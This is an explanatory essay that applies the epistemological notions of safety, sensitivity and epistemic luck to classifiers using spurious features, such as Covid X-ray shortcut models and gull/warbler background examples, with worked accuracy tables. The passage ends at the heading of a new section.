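# Safety, sensitivity and epistemic luck in classifiers that rely on spurious features

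## What do safety, sensitivity and epistemic luck mean, and how do they apply to a classifier?

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained image classifiers to detect Covid-19 in chest X-rays, following the methods behind several systems with impressive published results. Their classifiers did well on new X-rays from the same collections, partly because they responded to the space above a patient's shoulders, which differed between the Covid-positive and Covid-negative collections. If a hospital's X-rays happened to resemble those collections, such a classifier could be right about many of its patients for a reason unrelated to their lungs.

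Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge, have long discussed beliefs that are true by luck. Most hold that such a belief is not knowledge, however good the believer's reasons. Many explain what is missing by asking what would have happened if circumstances had been a little different. A belief is *safe*, roughly, if it could not easily have been false. It is *sensitive* if the believer would not have held it had it been false. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, uses safety to explain what is wrong with relying on the Covid classifier even where it performs well. Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, call this combination of epistemology and machine learning promising, but wonder how well such conditions fit with good statistical practice.

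### What a test score measures

A classifier is a model that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email. Developers collect examples with known labels, and a training program adjusts the model until its outputs mostly match those labels. The usual measure of success is accuracy. Grote and colleagues define the accuracy of a classifier f as the probability that f(X) = Y, where X is an input and Y is its correct label, drawn together at random from the distribution P that the examples come from.

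Nobody can inspect the whole of P, so developers estimate accuracy from a sample. An estimate from the same examples that shaped the model would be too high, so they split the data into a training set and a test set, and score the finished model on the held-out test set. If the N test examples are drawn at random from P and played no part in choosing the model, Hoeffding's inequality says that the probability of the test score differing from the true accuracy by ε or more is at most 2·exp(−2Nε²). For 10,000 images and a margin of two percentage points, that probability is less than one in a thousand.

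This guarantee is strong, but it covers only P. Suppose every Covid-positive X-ray in P comes from one archive and every Covid-negative X-ray from another. A classifier that detects the disease perfectly then gives the same output on every example in P as one that detects the archive perfectly, so no test sample from P, however large, can distinguish them. The training data behind the published Covid systems came close to this arrangement. Joseph Janizek, a co-author of the study, explained to the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that it lets a system learn to recognise datasets instead of disease.

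The space above the shoulders is a *spurious feature*, or shortcut, which is a feature that correlates with the label in the data because of circumstances that can change while the label stays the same. For example, a patient can stand differently for the X-ray without any change in whether they have Covid-19. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* describes patient positioning and text on the image as typical shortcuts in chest X-rays, and adds that the problem is not limited to Covid-19 or to particular model designs. In less clear cases, as Grote and colleagues point out, it can be hard to tell whether a statistical relationship is spurious, because that depends on causal facts that researchers often don't know.

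### Justified, true and still lucky

Bertrand Russell described the classic case of a lucky true belief in 1948. Someone looks at a clock that reads noon and believes that it is noon. The belief is true, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. The person has good reason for the belief, because clocks are normally good evidence of the time. The common verdict, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge*, is that the person still does not know that it is noon.

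Examples of this kind became a problem for epistemology in 1963, when Edmund Gettier published "Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?". Most epistemologists had assumed that the answer was yes. In one of Gettier's cases, Smith has excellent evidence that Jones owns a Ford, and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, though he has no idea where Brown is. Jones has just sold the Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith's belief is justified and true, but the facts that make it true are unconnected to the facts that justify it. Most philosophers concluded that knowledge requires some further connection between belief and truth, but after sixty years they still disagree about what that connection is.

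Reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979, is the view that a belief is justified if the process that formed it yields mostly true beliefs. It suits machine learning very well because, as Vandenburgh observes, someone who believes whatever a classifier outputs has a probability of believing the truth equal to the classifier's accuracy over the relevant situations. On this view, if the classifier is 95 percent accurate in those situations, the beliefs are justified. Philosophers who apply reliabilism to computer models usually want more evidence of reliability than a test score, such as a record of successful use.

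A reliable process can still produce a belief that is true by luck, as reading a clock did for Russell's observer. A program can also have a high success rate without using any information about individual patients. If 2 percent of patients have a disease, a program that outputs "healthy" for everybody is 98 percent accurate, and a doctor who believes it will nearly always be right.

Some luck is harmless, so it matters which kind is at issue. Imagine a bank robber whose mask slips for a moment, just as the teller looks up and recognises the bank's president. The teller was lucky to get that evidence but certainly knows who the robber is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* credits Mylan Engel with the distinction that explains the case. The teller has *evidential* luck, which is luck in having the evidence one has. Russell's observer has *veritic* luck, which is luck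 in the belief's being true, given how it was formed. Veritic luck is the kind that Engel takes to rule out knowledge. A hospital that chose an excellent classifier by flipping a coin between two vendors would have evidential luck, and its doctors could still learn a good deal from the outputs. (Philosophers also discuss *environmental* luck, the luck of meeting a genuine case where misleading ones are common, like one real barn among façades.)

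Duncan Pritchard defined veritic luck in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. A nearby world is a way things could easily have gone. On his definition, a true belief is veritically lucky if it is false in nearly all the nearby worlds in which the person forms it in the same way. Pritchard later treated luck as a matter of degree. Someone whom a sniper misses by a centimetre is luckier than someone missed by a metre, because less would have had to change for the bullet to hit.

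### Sensitivity and adherence

If a belief is true by luck, one natural thought is that the person would have held it even if it had been false. The sensitivity condition rules this out. Fred Dretske and Alvin Goldman published versions of it in the 1970s, and Robert Nozick gave it the best-known form in 1981, in a chapter that later appeared abridged as Nozick's *Knowledge and Scepticism* (1988). A person S who knows a proposition p must satisfy this condition:

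> If p were not true, S would not believe that p.

The sentence is a subjunctive conditional, a claim about what would have been the case. To evaluate it, philosophers usually consider the possible worlds most like the actual one in which p is false, and ask whether S believes p there. The belief based on the stopped clock fails this test. If it had been a few minutes before noon, the clock would still have shown noon and the observer would still have believed it. Gettier's Smith fails too, since he would still have believed the claim about the Ford if Brown had been in Madrid. Becker and Black describe the underlying requirement as a capacity to discriminate, meaning that the person's way of forming the belief must let them distinguish the situation in which p is true from the one in which it is false.

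Nozick's condition requires S to avoid error only in the situations that would arise if p were false, not in every conceivable situation where p is false. If there were no tree in the garden, there would be a bare patch of lawn, and nobody looking at it would believe there was a tree. A mad scientist could make someone hallucinate a tree, but this is irrelevant because it isn't what would have happened if the tree weren't there.

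Sensitivity is only half of the connection that Nozick wanted. The other half, now usually called *adherence*, is that if p were true, S would believe it. Since p is already true, this means that S would still believe p in close situations where p is true but other things differ. In Nozick's example, newspapers report a dictator's death in their first edition, and later all of them falsely deny it. One reader misses the denials and goes on believing the truth. That reader would have given up the belief on seeing any later edition, so the belief fails adherence, and Nozick concludes that the reader does not know that the dictator is dead. A belief with both properties *tracks* the truth. The stopped clock passes adherence, because it shows noon whenever it is noon. Several later philosophers, including Ernest Sosa and Saul Kripke, have denied that adherence has anything to do with knowledge,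 and the literature discusses it less than the other conditions.

Sensitivity needs one refinement before we can apply it. Suppose a grandmother sees that her visiting grandson is well. Had he been ill, the family would have told her he was well to spare her feelings, and she would have believed them. The simple sensitivity condition therefore implies that she doesn't know he is well, even though she is looking straight at him. Nozick fixed this by tying the condition to the method the person actually used to form the belief, which here is looking.

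Zhao (2025), in *On Mentioning Belief-Formation Methods in Sensitivity Subjunctives*, shows that a sensitivity condition can give different verdicts depending on where it mentions the belief-formation method. Some philosophers put the method in the if-clause: if p were false *and S used the same method*, S would not believe p. Others put it in the then-clause: if p were false, S would not believe p *by that method*. Both versions give the right verdict on the grandmother. If her eyesight were so poor that she could barely tell a sick person from a healthy one, her belief would be plainly lucky. It would still pass the then-clause version, but only because she wouldn't be using her eyes if her grandson were ill. It would fail the if-clause version, which considers a case where he is ill and she does look at him, because she could easily think he was well.

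Zhao thinks the if-clause version has its own problem. Ernie drops a bag of rubbish down a well-maintained chute and believes, a few moments later, that it is in the basement. Most people would say that Ernie knows this, even though he would still have believed it if the bag had snagged on the way down. Ordinary inductive knowledge therefore seems to fail the test, which is one reason many epistemologists no longer treat sensitivity as necessary for knowledge. Another is that sensitivity conflicts with a principle most of them find hard to give up, that people can extend their knowledge by deducing things from what they know. For example, you can know that you are in a coffee shop and deduce that you are not at home in bed dreaming of one. But the deduced belief isn't sensitive, because you would still hold it if you were in bed dreaming.

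### Safety

To test whether a belief is safe, we consider the situations in which the person forms it and check whether it is true in them, rather than supposing that the proposition is false and asking what the person would believe. Safety's three best-known defenders agree that knowledge requires it but disagree about the details, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out at length.

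Sosa's 1999 version of safety is the simplest: if S were to believe p, p would be true. *Beware of Safety* points out that, if this conditional is read in the usual way, every true belief would be safe, because the closest world in which someone holds a true belief is the actual one, where it is true. The condition therefore has to cover a range of close worlds. On Sosa's reading, p must be true in all the close worlds in which S believes it by the same method, so a single such world where p is false makes the belief unsafe.

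In Timothy Williamson's version of safety, someone who knows could not easily have been wrong in a similar case. He also allows no close errors, but he counts more things as errors. If I look at a tree and judge, correctly, that it is exactly 412 inches tall, my belief is unsafe, because I could easily have made the same judgement about a tree of 413 inches. A mistake about a *different* proposition can also count, if the person could easily have made it on a similar basis. Safety in this sense describes the structure of knowledge but doesn't give an independent test for it, because whether two cases are similar enough depends partly on whether we are already inclined to say that the person knows. *Truth and Subjunctive Theories of Knowledge* (2021) lists Williamson among those who think safe belief is necessary but not sufficient for knowledge.

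Pritchard's standard of safety tolerates more error than Sosa's or Williamson's. In the formulation he reached between 2007 and 2009, a belief is safe if it is true in *most* of the nearby worlds in which the person forms it in the same way, and in *all* of the very close ones. The difference matters in practice for classifiers, since hardly any are perfect. On Sosa's or Williamson's standard, one wrong output of the relevant kind, in a situation that could easily have arisen, makes the correct output unsafe. On Pritchard's, the correct output's safety depends on how easily that situation could have arisen and how many others there are like it.

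Pritchard's tolerance also leaves some beliefs neither safe nor veritically lucky. If a belief is false in a third of the nearby worlds, including some very close ones, it is unsafe on all three versions. But it is not veritically lucky if that requires being false in nearly all nearby worlds. Engel's looser description could cover both this belief and those that are lucky in Pritchard's strict sense.

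*Reliabilism and Defeat* defines reliabilism about justification in terms of the expected share of true beliefs among those a method forms, and safety in terms of whether a belief formed on a similar basis could easily have been false. A method can therefore have a very high expected share of true beliefs even if it could easily have led to error in a particular case. *The Epistemic Risk of Risk* (2026), which applies Pritchard's ideas to financial risk management, explains that an improbable event may be close because only a small disturbance would bring it about, while an event with a fair probability may be remote because much would have to change first. Lottery tickets are the standard example of an event that is improbable but close.

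### Why the two conditions differ

Sensitivity and safety are distinct conditions, though they look equivalent. Sensitivity is "if p were false, S would not believe p", and Sosa's safety is "if S believed p, p would be true". Each is the contrapositive of the other, and in ordinary logic "if A then B" is equivalent to "if not B then not A". Subjunctive conditionals don't obey that rule, as the philosopher David Lewis showed in 1973 with a story about a party. Olga went to the party. Boris wanted to go but stayed away to avoid her, although she would have been happy to see him. So "if Boris had gone, Olga would still have gone" is true, but its contrapositive, "if Olga had not gone, Boris would still not have gone", is false.

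So the conditional "if Boris had gone, Olga would still have gone" is true. Its contrapositive, "if Olga had not gone, Boris would not have gone", is false, because he would have gone eagerly if she had stayed away. The first conditional is about a situation in which Boris changes his plans, and the second is about one in which Olga changes hers. What holds in the first situation need not hold in the second.

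A belief can also be safe without being sensitive. In Jonathan Vogel's example, I believe that not all seventy-two players will score a hole-in-one in the first round on a notoriously difficult hole at the course where the Masters is played. On most views of closeness, there is no close situation in which they all do, so my belief is safe. But if they were all going to, I would still believe beforehand that they wouldn't, so my belief isn't sensitive.

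In Goldman's example, Mary has a belief that is sensitive but unsafe. She takes her temperature with a faulty thermometer, which happens to give the correct reading of 38°C. Her belief is sensitive because, in the closest situation where her temperature is different, her son distracts her and she forms no belief about it. It is unsafe because, in a slightly less close situation, she reads the thermometer and forms a false belief.

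However, an insensitive belief is also unsafe if it could easily have been false. When a belief in p is insensitive, the person would still believe p by the same method in the closest situation where p is false. If that situation is close enough to count for safety, the belief is unsafe by Sosa's standard or Williamson's. An insensitive belief can be safe on those standards only when every situation in which it is false is fairly remote, as with the seventy-two holes-in-one. When a classifier diagnoses the next patient in a clinic, the patient's disease status could usually have easily been different, so an insensitive prediction is usually unsafe as well.

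### Two words with other meanings

"Safety" and "sensitivity" mean something else to the people who build and use classifiers. In discussions of AI, "safety" nearly always means freedom from harm. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) argues that this kind of safety belongs to the whole system of people, rules and machines in which a model operates, and that reliable outputs are neither enough for it nor always necessary. Epistemic safety is a property of a single belief, and it doesn't determine whether the belief leads to harm. A doctor's safe belief about an X-ray can still lead to a harmful treatment, while a museum visitor's belief about the species of a stuffed bird will harm nobody even if it is unsafe.

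"Sensitivity" is more confusing, because papers on disease classifiers also use the word in its medical sense. *Human-level COVID-19 diagnosis from low-dose CT scans* reports a Covid-19 sensitivity of 89.5 percent for its model. This is the true-positive rate, the share of Covid cases that the model labelled as Covid. A program that outputs "Covid-19" for everybody has a medical sensitivity of 100 percent but no epistemic sensitivity, because it would give the same output if the patient did not have Covid. Machine-learning researchers also call a model "sensitive to" a feature if changing the feature changes the output. In that sense, the Covid classifier is sensitive to the wrong feature.

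### From beliefs to classifiers

Knowledge conditions apply to beliefs. It is doubtful that a classifier has beliefs, but its user does. Vandenburgh treats a classifier's output as evidence for the user, and says that trusting the classifier means taking its output as sufficient for belief. The belief to assess is then the user's. For example, a doctor runs a model on an X-ray, the model outputs "Covid-19", and the doctor comes to believe that the patient has Covid-19. The doctor's method of forming this belief is to accept the output of this fixed model.

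"Fixed" means that the model's internal settings stay the same. If the developers retrain it, they have created a new method, and a better version next month doesn't help today's patient. Philosophers have never agreed on how finely to divide methods, so the choice of method needs some defence. This is the *generality problem* for reliabilism, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it also applies to safety. "Trust medical software" is too coarse a description, because it would count the errors of unrelated programs against a good one.

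Describing the method too finely is a worse problem. Williamson divides methods very finely. He counts believing that someone is married because of their ring as one method when the person wears the ring reliably and as another when they don't. A defender of the Covid classifier might likewise say that the doctor's method was "accept the model's output on X-rays where shoulder position and disease go together". The doctor could hardly go wrong by that method, but only because the description builds in the correct answer. It is better to hold fixed only the model and the user's acceptance of it as the method, and to let the patient and the image vary as part of the situation. *Modal Security* (2020) similarly formulates safety relative to the method that people actually used.

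With the method settled, the conditions can be applied to an actual case in which the model's output is correct.

*Safety*: in every close situation where the model gives this same output, the output is correct.

*Sensitivity*: in the closest situation where the correct label is different, the model's output is different.

*Adherence*: in every close situation where the correct label is the same, the model's output is the same.

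Let x be the actual input and y its correct label, and suppose the classifier is right, so f(x) = y. Let x′ and y′ be the input and correct label in some alternative situation. Safety requires that y′ = y in every close situation where f(x′) = f(x). Sensitivity requires that f(x′) ≠ f(x) in the closest situation where y′ ≠ y. Adherence requires that f(x′) = f(x) in every close situation where y′ = y. These are the strict forms. Pritchard's version of safety replaces "every close situation" with "every very close situation and most of the other close ones".

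Safety, as stated, concerns only outputs with the same label, so a model's "Covid-19" outputs could be safe even if its "no Covid-19" outputs were very unreliable. Williamson's fuller version would also count at least some of those other errors. Sensitivity requires a different output, but that output need not be correct. If a model chooses among Covid-19, pneumonia and healthy, and it would have answered "pneumonia" had the patient been healthy, its actual answer of "Covid-19" still counts as sensitive.

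The classifier definitions also concern whether the output is correct, whereas the philosophers' definitions concern whether a particular proposition is true. This matters when the proposition could not have been false. For example, a photograph shows a dog, the model outputs "dog", and the user believes "that is a dog". That animal could not have been a wolf, so there is no possible world in which exactly this belief is false, and a careless reading would make it safe automatically. But a wolf could have stood in front of the camera, and the user would then have formed a similar belief about the wolf. Williamson and Pritchard therefore both count errors about other objects, and the classifier definitions do the same, so a close situation may contain a different animal or patient.

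The problem raised by Nozick's grandmother case also arises when the sensitivity condition is applied to a classifier. If the patient had not had Covid-19, perhaps there would have been no cough, no hospital visit and no X-ray. The model would then have given no output, which is enough to make the doctor's belief sensitive on Zhao's then-clause version. To learn something useful about the model, we need to consider the closest situation in which the label is different but somebody still takes the image and runs the model on it. This is the if-clause version, which also closes the loophole that let Mary's thermometer pass because of a distracting child. However, it faces the problem of Ernie's rubbish chute, so an insensitive output is a warning about the user's claim to know but may not settle whether they know.

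A sensitive output can still be unsafe under these definitions. Vandenburgh imagines a Covid detector that separates Covid patients from healthy people very well but labels SARS as Covid. When a Covid patient would otherwise have been healthy, the detector's output is sensitive. But that output is still unsafe if the hospital also has many SARS patients, because the detector could easily have tested one of them instead and labeled the SARS as Covid.

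Each condition has a rough counterpart among the rates that medical researchers report for a test, which makes a convenient way to remember them:

| Condition | Situations that matter | What must happen in them | Nearest familiar rate, for the output "Covid-19" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Close ones with the same output | The output is correct | Precision: the share of "Covid-19" outputs that are correct |
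| Sensitivity | The closest one with a different label | The output changes | Specificity: the share of people without Covid-19 whom the model does not label "Covid-19" |
| Adherence | Close ones with the same label | The output stays the same | True-positive rate, or medical sensitivity |

So the medical term "sensitivity" is closest to Nozick's *adherence*, and Nozick's sensitivity is closest to the medical "specificity". These matches are only rough, because a rate averages over a distribution of patients, while a modal condition concerns one patient's case and the situations close to it, including some that could easily arise but that the distribution leaves out. In the two-archive example, both classifiers score 100 percent on all three rates.

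*Justification-Based Reliability in Machine Learning* (2019) equates a classifier's "belief" with its output, rather than locating the belief in the user, and asks when that output is justified. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) applies epistemic luck directly to language models that act correctly while giving incorrect explanations. It uses Sosa's later distinction between success that comes from competence and success that comes from luck, and counts these outputs as lucky successes.

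The conditions above lead to the same verdict whether they are applied to the model's output or to the belief of a user who accepts whatever the model outputs. Such a user's belief is true when the output is correct and false when it is incorrect, in the actual situation and in every alternative to it, so the belief is safe exactly when the output is, and likewise for sensitivity. Someone who thinks that talk of a model's beliefs is nonsense can therefore assess the doctor instead and reach the same verdicts. The verdicts can differ only when the user doesn't simply accept the output. A radiologist who looks at the lungs before agreeing with the model is using a different method, and may have a safe belief where the model's output alone would have been unsafe.

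## Could a correct output based on a spurious feature easily have been wrong?

A model can score well at telling gulls from warblers without using the birds at all. Gulls live mostly near water and warblers in woods and gardens, so water in the background of a photograph is good evidence that the bird is a gull. Vandenburgh accepts that a model using this shortcut could be very reliable in practice, but argues that its correct outputs would still be unsafe.

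The argument starts with a model that correctly labels a photograph of a gull on water "gull". If the bird and the background are treated as separate, the gull can be replaced with a warbler while the water stays the same. If the model was relying on the water, it still outputs "gull", which is now wrong. The original output is therefore unsafe, because the same model gives the same output in a similar situation and is mistaken.

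The birds come from an experiment in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* (2021), in which Makar, Packer and colleagues cut gulls and warblers out of one collection of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds from another. In one version of their training data, 90 percent of the images with water showed gulls and 90 percent of those with land showed warblers. They assume that bird and background are correlated although neither causes the other, often because both depend on a third factor, such as where people collected the images. If that factor changes, the correlation can change too, but a landbird in front of water is still a landbird, as *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out.

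The swap is trivial with pasted images, but with real photographs it is less obvious that it leads to a *close* situation. An image editor can put a warbler on any pond, but safety concerns the ways things could easily have gone, and Vandenburgh warns against judging that by comparing images. If a patient had stood a few centimetres to the left, the pixels of the X-ray could differ greatly, even though the situation would be almost the same. If a hacker had replaced a healthy patient's X-ray with an exact copy of a Covid patient's, the two images would be identical despite the very different circumstances. We can therefore use an edited photograph to find out what the model would output for a warbler on that pond, but whether a warbler could easily have been there depends on facts about birds.

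Vandenburgh concedes in a footnote that animals and backgrounds aren't independent, since a habitat affects which animals live in it. He offers two possible reasons for treating them as independent anyway: someone can change either without changing the other, and much of the correlation may come from other causes. The first reason seems too weak for this purpose. It shows that a photograph of a warbler on water is possible, but not that one could easily have arisen. A collection of photographs in which some warblers are on water would be better evidence.

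### Two models with the same accuracy

Suppose a collection has 500 photographs of gulls, 475 of them on water, and 500 of warblers, 475 of them on land. These proportions, both 95 percent, match those in the training images of Waterbirds, a benchmark of birds pasted onto backgrounds that *Inference Dynamics* (2026) describes.

Model A uses only the background. It outputs "gull" when the background is water and "warbler" when it is land, so it classifies 950 of the 1,000 photographs correctly. Twenty-five of its 500 "gull" outputs are for photographs of warblers.

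Model B uses only the bird's shape. It is always right on the 900 clear photographs. The other 100, 50 of each bird, are too blurred for the shape to help, and B does no better on them than a coin flip. Suppose it gets 25 of each bird right. Then B is also right 950 times, and 25 of its 500 "gull" outputs are also for warblers.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Gulls with the output "gull" | 475 | 475 |
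| Gulls with the output "warbler" | 25 | 25 |
| Warblers with the output "warbler" | 475 | 475 |
| Warblers with the output "gull" | 25 | 25 |
| Where the errors are | Birds on the unusual background | Blurred photographs |
| Correct outputs that are safe, if the bird could easily have been the other kind | 0 of 950 | 900 of 950 |

The first four rows are identical, so the models have the same accuracy, precision and true-positive rate. These counts alone are not enough to distinguish the models.

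The last row differs because A's output depends only on the background. If each photograph is a pair (y, v), where y is the bird and v is the background, then A(y′, v) = A(y, v) for every y′. So every photograph that A classifies correctly has a counterpart with the same background and the other bird, which A misclassifies. This includes the warblers, since A would have output "warbler" for a gull standing in the same field. If these counterparts are close, none of A's 950 correct outputs is safe by Sosa's or Williamson's standard. By Pritchard's more tolerant standard, the outputs are unsafe only if the counterparts are very close or numerous.

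A's 25 mistaken "gull" outputs are relevant here only because they show that warblers do turn up on water. They don't make A's other outputs unsafe, since B makes just as many mistakes of that kind and most of its correct outputs are still safe.

When B labels a clear photograph of a gull "gull", its output is safe because no change of bird or background would lead to a wrong "gull" as long as the photograph is clear. If a warbler had been there instead, B would have output "warbler", and safety only concerns situations where the output is the same. If the gull had been on land, B would still have output "gull" and been right. However, B's 50 correct outputs on blurred photographs are unsafe because a blurred warbler could easily have led to the same output.

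One objection to counting the 900 as safe is that the photographer's hand could easily have shaken and blurred the picture. In that case, the bird might have been a warbler and B might have output "gull". If the user's method is to accept whatever B outputs, this looks like a close error for the clear photographs too.

Williamson faces the same problem with human eyesight. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone looks at a pencil on a desk and then walks slowly backwards until it is only a blur. If looking at the pencil counts as one method throughout, the errors they could make from far away would prevent them from knowing that there is a pencil on the desk, even close up. Williamson therefore counts looking from close up and from far away as different methods. Similarly, we can take the user's method to be accepting B's output on clear photographs.

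This method is narrower than accepting all of B's outputs, but unlike "X-rays where shoulder position and disease go together", it doesn't build in the correct answer, because anyone can see that a photograph is sharp without knowing which bird is in it. Restricting the method to sharp photographs would not help model A, which labels a warbler on water "gull" even when the photograph is sharp. A would need a restriction to places that warblers never reach, where the correlation could not easily break.

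Researchers often make the opposite swap from Vandenburgh's. *Inference Dynamics* describes keeping every pixel of the bird and replacing a water background with land, or land with water. If someone did this to a gull on water, A would switch from "gull" to "warbler". This error is a failure of adherence if the gull could easily have been on land. It doesn't show that the original "gull" was unsafe in the sense used here, because the output has changed. But it does show that A depends on the background, which gives us reason to expect that A would also label a warbler on water "gull".

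### Does a correlation of 99.9 percent make model A safe?

Now suppose the correlation is much stronger. There are 10,000 gulls, 9,990 of them on water, and 10,000 warblers, 9,990 of them on land. Model A hasn't changed, but it is now 99.9 percent accurate, and only 10 of its 10,000 "gull" outputs are for warblers. Whether its correct outputs have become safe depends on what makes a situation close to the actual one.

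Vandenburgh finds it plausible that a situation is nearby if its probability, given the model's output, is above some threshold. He doesn't name a figure, but 1 percent will serve as an example. In the first collection, the probability that the bird is a warbler, given that A outputs "gull", is 25/500, or 5 percent. This is above the threshold, so A's correct "gull" outputs are unsafe. In the second collection, the probability is 10/10,000, or 0.1 percent, so they are safe. With a 1 percent threshold, these outputs become safe when the correlation reaches 99 percent.

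But in the first collection, the probability that the bird is a warbler given that B outputs "gull" is also 5 percent. If we consider only the output, both models therefore get the same verdict under the threshold. To distinguish them, we have to condition on the photograph being clear as well. The probability for B is then zero. For A it is still 5 percent, if blur is equally common for each combination of bird and background. So anyone who defines closeness by probability must also say which facts about the actual case to hold fixed, and different choices can lead to different verdicts.

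Small probabilities of error also add up over many outputs. Suppose a user accepts 1,000 of A's "gull" outputs in the second collection, and the errors are independent. The probability that all 1,000 are correct is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 percent. The belief that all 1,000 birds are gulls would therefore fail the 1 percent threshold by a wide margin, even though each correct output could pass it.

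Williamson thinks that safety doesn't work like this. In his example, reported in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone is safe from being shot by X, by Y, by Z and by anybody else, so they are safe from being shot. The inference would fail if "safe" meant only "at small risk", so Williamson takes it to mean "at no risk", in line with his ban on close errors. But he also allows that a situation may be distant because something in it goes against a trend. A defender of model A could use this to argue that a warbler on water is distant when 99.9 percent of warblers are on land.

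On the main alternative view, a situation is close if little would have to change for it to come about. *In defence of the modal account of legal risk* (Pritchard, 2022) contrasts winning the lottery, which needs only a few coloured balls to fall differently, with Pritchard winning an Olympic gold medal in the 100 metres, which would require enormous changes. *Generative AI is untrustworthy* (Pritchard, 2026) makes the same point with a parachute that opens 99 percent of the time but, because of a design flaw, comes close to failing every time someone pulls the cord.

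On this view, a stronger correlation doesn't in itself make A's outputs safe. If a gull on a pond flew off and a warbler in a bush on the bank landed on a stone in the water, A would output "gull" for the warbler. The change needed to produce this error is no larger in the second collection than in the first.

Still, some things that could raise the correlation would also make errors more remote. Pritchard gives the example of a nuclear power station with a second safety system that starts if the first one fails. The second system makes a disaster both less probable and more remote, because more would have to go wrong. Suppose an editor removes photographs of warblers on water before the collection goes to model A. For A to output "gull" for a warbler, a warbler would have to be on the water and the editor would have to miss it. Another collection might have a 99.9 percent correlation only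 because few warblers happened to visit the ponds that year. A would have the same accuracy on both collections, but its outputs might be safe only on the first.

This account of closeness is disputed. *Lotteries, Possible Worlds, and Probability* (2022) argues that Pritchard's approach has no advantage over one based on probability. Pritchard also thinks that people can learn from a newspaper that their lottery ticket lost, because a lot would have to go wrong for it to print the wrong result. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a small technical glitch might be enough, and that this could be a smaller change than several balls falling differently. Similarly, if a speck of dust on the lens could make a warbler look like a gull, B's outputs on clear photographs might be unsafe too. Someone who wants to count A's outputs as unsafe and B's as safe therefore can't say that every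 small change matters.

Vandenburgh, in *A Causal Safety Criterion for Knowledge*, takes a third approach, replacing closeness with causal relevance. He still uses a probability threshold, but only for failures in the causal relationships that connect the fact with the evidence. If the evidence has no causal bearing on a variable, that variable's other possible values remain relevant, however improbable. This is why, on his account, someone holding a lottery ticket can't know from the odds alone that it will lose.

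If bird and background are independent variables, as in Vandenburgh's argument about shortcuts, then A's output is causally connected only with the background. The possibility of a warbler remains relevant even at 99.9 percent, so A's correct outputs are not causally safe. But perhaps the habitat determines both which birds are present and what is behind them. The case then resembles Vandenburgh's example of a party, in which the host's plan causes both what a guest hears about the location and where the party takes place. Vandenburgh thinks the guest can know where it will be because exceptions are rare. A warbler on water would be a rare exception of the same kind, and reasonable to ignore. So whether A's outputs are causally safe could depend on whether animals and backgrounds are independent, which is the question raised in the footnote.

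### When half the warblers are on water

Suppose the warblers in the first collection spread out, so that 250 are on water and 250 are on land, while the gulls stay where they were. Model A then gets 475 gulls and 250 warblers right, or 725 of the 1,000 photographs. Its accuracy falls from 95 percent to 72.5 percent.

In general, if there are equally many gulls and warblers,

accuracy of A = ½ × (share of gulls on water + share of warblers on land).

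Here that is ½ × (0.95 + 0.50) = 0.725. If both shares fell to 5 percent, A's accuracy would be 5 percent. Model B's accuracy stays at 95 percent as long as the amount of blur in the photographs doesn't change. Makar and colleagues define a family of distributions that differ in this way, with the proportion of each bird fixed and the proportion on each background varying. They show that a predictor that doesn't rely on the background has the same expected loss, a measure of how bad its errors are, on every distribution in the family.

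The shift also raises the probability of error well above any plausible threshold. A now outputs "gull" 725 times, and 250 of those birds are warblers, so more than a third of its "gull" outputs are wrong. Vandenburgh suggests that background features might shift like this in zoos and people's backyards. On the probability view, A's output for the same photograph of a gull could be safe in a place where 99.9 percent of warblers stay on land and unsafe in a zoo.

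The fall in accuracy measures how many errors A would make under one particular shift, but it is not what makes the original outputs unsafe. A's output for last Tuesday's gull was unsafe if a warbler could easily have been on the pond that day, even if the warblers never spread out and A's accuracy stays at 95 percent.

### What the verdict requires

Vandenburgh's argument requires that the model would give the same output if the other bird were there, not just that the model uses the background. Vandenburgh shows this with a tiny model whose task is to report whether x is 0 or 1. The model also receives an irrelevant number y, which is also 0 or 1. It calculates z = x + 0.3xy and outputs 1 if z is more than 0.5. When x and y are both 1, z is 1.3, and y contributes 0.3 of that. If y had been 0, z would have been 1 and the output would have been the same. When x is 0, z is 0 whatever y is.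 The model is therefore always right and its outputs are safe, even though it uses an irrelevant feature.

A bird classifier, model C, could work similarly. It starts with a score of 1 for the shape of a gull, −1 for the shape of a warbler, and 0 if the photograph is too blurred to tell. It then adds 0.3 for water, subtracts 0.3 for land, and outputs "gull" if the total is positive. On clear photographs the shape always determines the output, so C's 900 correct outputs there are as safe as B's. If 95 of the 100 blurred birds are on their usual background, C also gets those 95 right, but these outputs are unsafe for the same reason as A's, because the background alone determines them.

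C's accuracy is 99.5 percent, higher than that of A or B. It is still about 97 percent after half the warblers move to water, if the blurred photographs shift in the same proportion as the rest. So using a spurious feature can improve a model's accuracy and leave most of its correct outputs safe. To identify the unsafe ones, we need to know for which photographs the background determines the output.

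The argument also requires that the correlation could change. In the first collection, the 25 warblers on water are good evidence that it could. If all the photographs came from places that warblers cannot reach, an edited picture of a warbler would still show how A works, but it wouldn't show a case that could easily have occurred.

Finally, the argument depends on how we judge closeness, which matters most when the data contain no exceptions. Suppose all 500 gulls are on water and all 500 warblers are on land, just as all the X-rays of each kind came from one archive in the earlier example. Model A is then 100 percent accurate. If we judge closeness by probability and estimate the probabilities from this collection, the probability of a warbler on water is zero and all of A's outputs are safe. If we judge it by how little would have to change, A's "gull" is unsafe, because the bird could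 have been a warbler in a bush beside the pond.

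## Would the classifier have answered differently if the label had been different?

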